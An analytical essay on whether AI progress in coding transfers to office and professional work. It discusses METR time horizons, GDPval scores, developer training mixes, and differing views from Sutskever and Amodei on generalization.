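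Even a very strong common factor would have two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so raising it improves the model at everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

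Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. He treats 39 language models like people taking a battery of 14 tests. The comparison has a weakness because companies decide which skills to develop together in a model, and people's skills don't develop that way.

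### Why scores rise together

Developers usually change several things between releases. They may start from a larger or better pretrained model, train it longer on code, and add more training on office tasks. Suppose a new release gains 15 points on a coding test and 13 on an office test. This table uses invented numbers to show two ways that could have happened.

| Source of the gain | Coding test | Office test, if code does not transfer | Office test, if code transfers |
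|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretrained model | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| More training on code | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| More training on office tasks | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 13 | 13 |

Someone who sees only the totals can't tell the last two columns apart. Testing more releases doesn't help much if the developer increases everything in each one. To measure transfer, the developer would have to vary only the amount of code training, as *To Mix or To Merge* did with its small model.

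If training on code improves other skills, a company that spends its whole training budget on coding for a year should still produce a better office assistant; otherwise, its scores on office tasks should stall. But as long as companies fund both kinds of training, a fast rise in coding scores will usually come with a rise in office scores. Coding progress will then look like a good predictor of office scores even if training on code contributes nothing to them.

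Comparing developers provides some evidence about transfer, because some emphasize code much more than others. Cognition's SWE-2, for example, performs about as well as the best general models on repository work but not on harder, more varied terminal tasks. However, developers that differ in emphasis usually also differ in their pretrained models.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that developers probably haven't trained them on. If scores on that test still followed the general component, this would support the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. Tests on which the best models do badly also get more attention, which could make skills look more separate than they are.

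### What developers disclose about the mix

Some developers of open models, including NVIDIA and DeepSeek, list the kinds of task they trained on. Coding probably gets more attention than any other subject. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), a report from Paper Instruments, which trains models for office work, claims that coding has consistently had the largest share of reinforcement learning in recent published work on training agents with synthetic tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception by number of tasks, with about twice as many for search as for coding. But a coding task can take far more computing, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to how much a model learned from each kind.

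The heads of two leading companies have described the mix only in general terms. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, from what he hears, every company has teams that build new training environments and add them to the mix (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that training began with simple tasks such as mathematics contests, broadened to include code, and was now moving to many other tasks (*Dario Amodei*, February 2026). Neither gave proportions, so we can't fill in a table like the one above for a real model.

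### Task horizons in other domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's main estimates come mostly from software tasks, but its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks, including ones for mathematics, science and computer use.

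Leaving out a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, the model is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the model's horizon, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, and $\beta$ measures how much harder longer tasks are. On METR's software tasks, $\beta$ averages about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon would then complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

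| Domain | Horizon of the best models, early to mid-2025 | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest programming, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating computers and websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

The similar growth rates in the first two rows are consistent with either transfer or joint training, but the difference in level is more informative. Models that could handle software tasks of an hour or more could manage only a minute or two of clicking through ordinary programs, so coding skill clearly hadn't produced an equal skill at using a computer screen. Poor tools may have been part of the problem. OSWorld attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But the gap was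 about as large on WebArena, where models could read a page's underlying structure instead of an image of it.

Tesla's slower progress is not evidence about transfer in language models, because its driving software is a different system. METR also considers its results for individual domains noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and for one mathematics set a METR researcher timed himself. The choice of benchmarks probably makes progress look too uniform, because tests that are easy to run and score are also easy to train for. METR notes that the benchmarks barely test the skills needed in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

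More recent evidence comes from tasks that require judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers work relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

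In these results, models were still weaker at judgment than at coding. Scores from several generations of models would be needed to tell whether judgment is improving, and whether it is improving more slowly than coding. The bar for a "useful" evaluation may also be high, and many human researchers might not meet it either.

### Coding and office documents since August 2025

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests professional work in fields such as mechanical engineering, social work and real estate. The model receives documents describing a task and has to produce a new document. For example, it might get a spreadsheet of purchase orders and have to list the likely data entry errors. The score is the share of tasks on which graders rate the model's work at least as good as a professional's.

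When GDPval came out in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. By November 2026, the best models scored more than 85%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

Progress on software tasks was also fast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in the same month as Opus 4.1, a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

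Converting both gains to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, puts them in roughly the same units. A 16-hour horizon is seven times as long as GPT-5's. With a slope of 0.6, that increase multiplies the odds of completing a given task by about 5.4. Going from 47.6% to 85% on GDPval multiplies the odds by about 6.2. The software gain took about nine months and the GDPval gain about fifteen, so coding seems to have advanced faster than office documents, but not by much.

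This comparison is very rough. The later figures come from different models, and both could be too low, since the best GDPval scores are above 85% and METR can't measure long horizons well. GDPval's graders also compare a model's work with a professional's, while METR's tasks are mostly pass or fail. The comparison still shows that more than coding improved. But if companies trained models on office documents during these months, as they now do with many kinds of work, GDPval scores could have risen without any transfer from code.

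### Two students

Patel asked Sutskever in 2025 why models did so well on tests when their economic impact was so much smaller. Sutskever suggested that companies choose training tasks partly with benchmarks in mind, and that what models learn from these tasks generalizes poorly. He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

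The analogy shows that the same contest score can be a weaker sign of general ability when it took more practice to reach. This is a good reason to be careful with the coding scores of heavily trained models, and it fits the results for Nemotron-Cascade, where training on contest problems barely improved the models at fixing bugs in real software. The analogy doesn't show that long practice is harmful. The second student got nearly as far with a hundredth of the work and is presumably more talented, which would explain the better career.

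Amodei is more optimistic, although he was not replying to Sutskever. Patel had raised an objection with him, which Patel loosely attributed to the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. The objection is that companies wouldn't need to build special environments to teach models Excel or a web browser if models could learn as people do.

Amodei answered by comparing reinforcement learning to pretraining. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of text, which he remembers as mostly fan fiction, and did not generalize well to other kinds of writing. Generalization appeared only with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as its tasks become more varied. He told Patel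 that the new environments are meant to get models to generalize, not to cover every skill.

Both men think that narrow training generalizes badly, so neither would expect contest programming alone to make a model good at legal work. They disagree about whether training on a wide enough range of tasks fixes this. Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures in the interview, and his company has a strong commercial interest in the claim being true.

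Sutskever's interview helps identify a weakness in Amodei's comparison with pretraining. In pretraining, developers could use nearly all the text they had, and text from the web was already varied. In reinforcement learning, someone has to choose and build each environment, so even a large collection may reflect what is easy to build. However, training on Surge AI's varied office tasks did improve software repair, which is the kind of effect Amodei predicts.

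One way to test Amodei's prediction would be to train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total amount of training, and test them all on kinds that were not in any copy's training. If he is right, scores on the new kinds should rise clearly with the variety of training tasks. He is less sure about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, and called this his one bit of fundamental uncertainty.

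### Work that is hard to simulate

Understanding AI argued in November 2026 that most professions will not follow programming, because companies can't build realistic training environments for them. The argument is based on the "sim-to-real gap" in robotics. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk entirely in simulation, and what it learned worked on the real robot without changes. Researchers who tried the same method for hammering a nail had much less success. Unlike the floor, a hammer moves during the task, shifting in the robot's hand, and a small error in the simulated forces can teach a technique that fails in reality.

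Programming can be simulated accurately because a language such as Python has exact rules, so a program behaves the same way in training as it does in use. Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, has made mathematics similar. But most professional work involves other people, and nobody can simulate a client or an opposing lawyer accurately enough. The article gives this as a reason to doubt that high GDPval scores mean agents will take over finance, law or architecture in 2027. GDPval tests only the part of the job that starts and ends with a document.

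Paper Instruments used reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, and reports an average gain of 4.1 points on six benchmarks of office work. The gain is modest, and these are the company's own results. Because no program can check a business memo, the company wrote a list of criteria for each task. One criterion required a note to separate what a company's board could approve immediately from what still needed a lawyer's clearance. Requiring a particular phrase would have rejected good answers, while asking only for a "useful" update would have accepted incomplete ones.

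The same report also gives some support to the simulation argument. Paper Instruments decided against training on records of real users, partly because people leave so much unsaid. Someone who asks about the top ten medical technology companies might mean by revenue or by market value, and a fixed reward that accepts only one reading would penalize a model for choosing the other. The synthetic tasks avoid this problem by stating everything clearly. But office work often involves working out what a colleague means, or knowing when to ask, and a model trained only on clear requests gets no practice at either.

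Even within software, benchmark results differ from performance on real work. METR reports on its horizon page that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam found from data inside OpenAI and Google that AI handled much shorter tasks in real research there than benchmark trends would predict. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those trends implied. If coding benchmarks overstate progress even in technical work, they are a still weaker guide to performance in law or social work.

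The simulation argument also assumes that transfer is limited, because a company needs a realistic simulation of a lawyer's job only if models have to practise that job to become good at it. If Amodei is right about variety, a model could learn to handle clients by training on many other tasks, none of which closely simulates legal work. In a small example from customer service, DeepSeek's synthetic everyday tasks improved its model's results on τ²-bench. But the customers in that test are also simulated, so the result can't show whether the skill would transfer to real ones.
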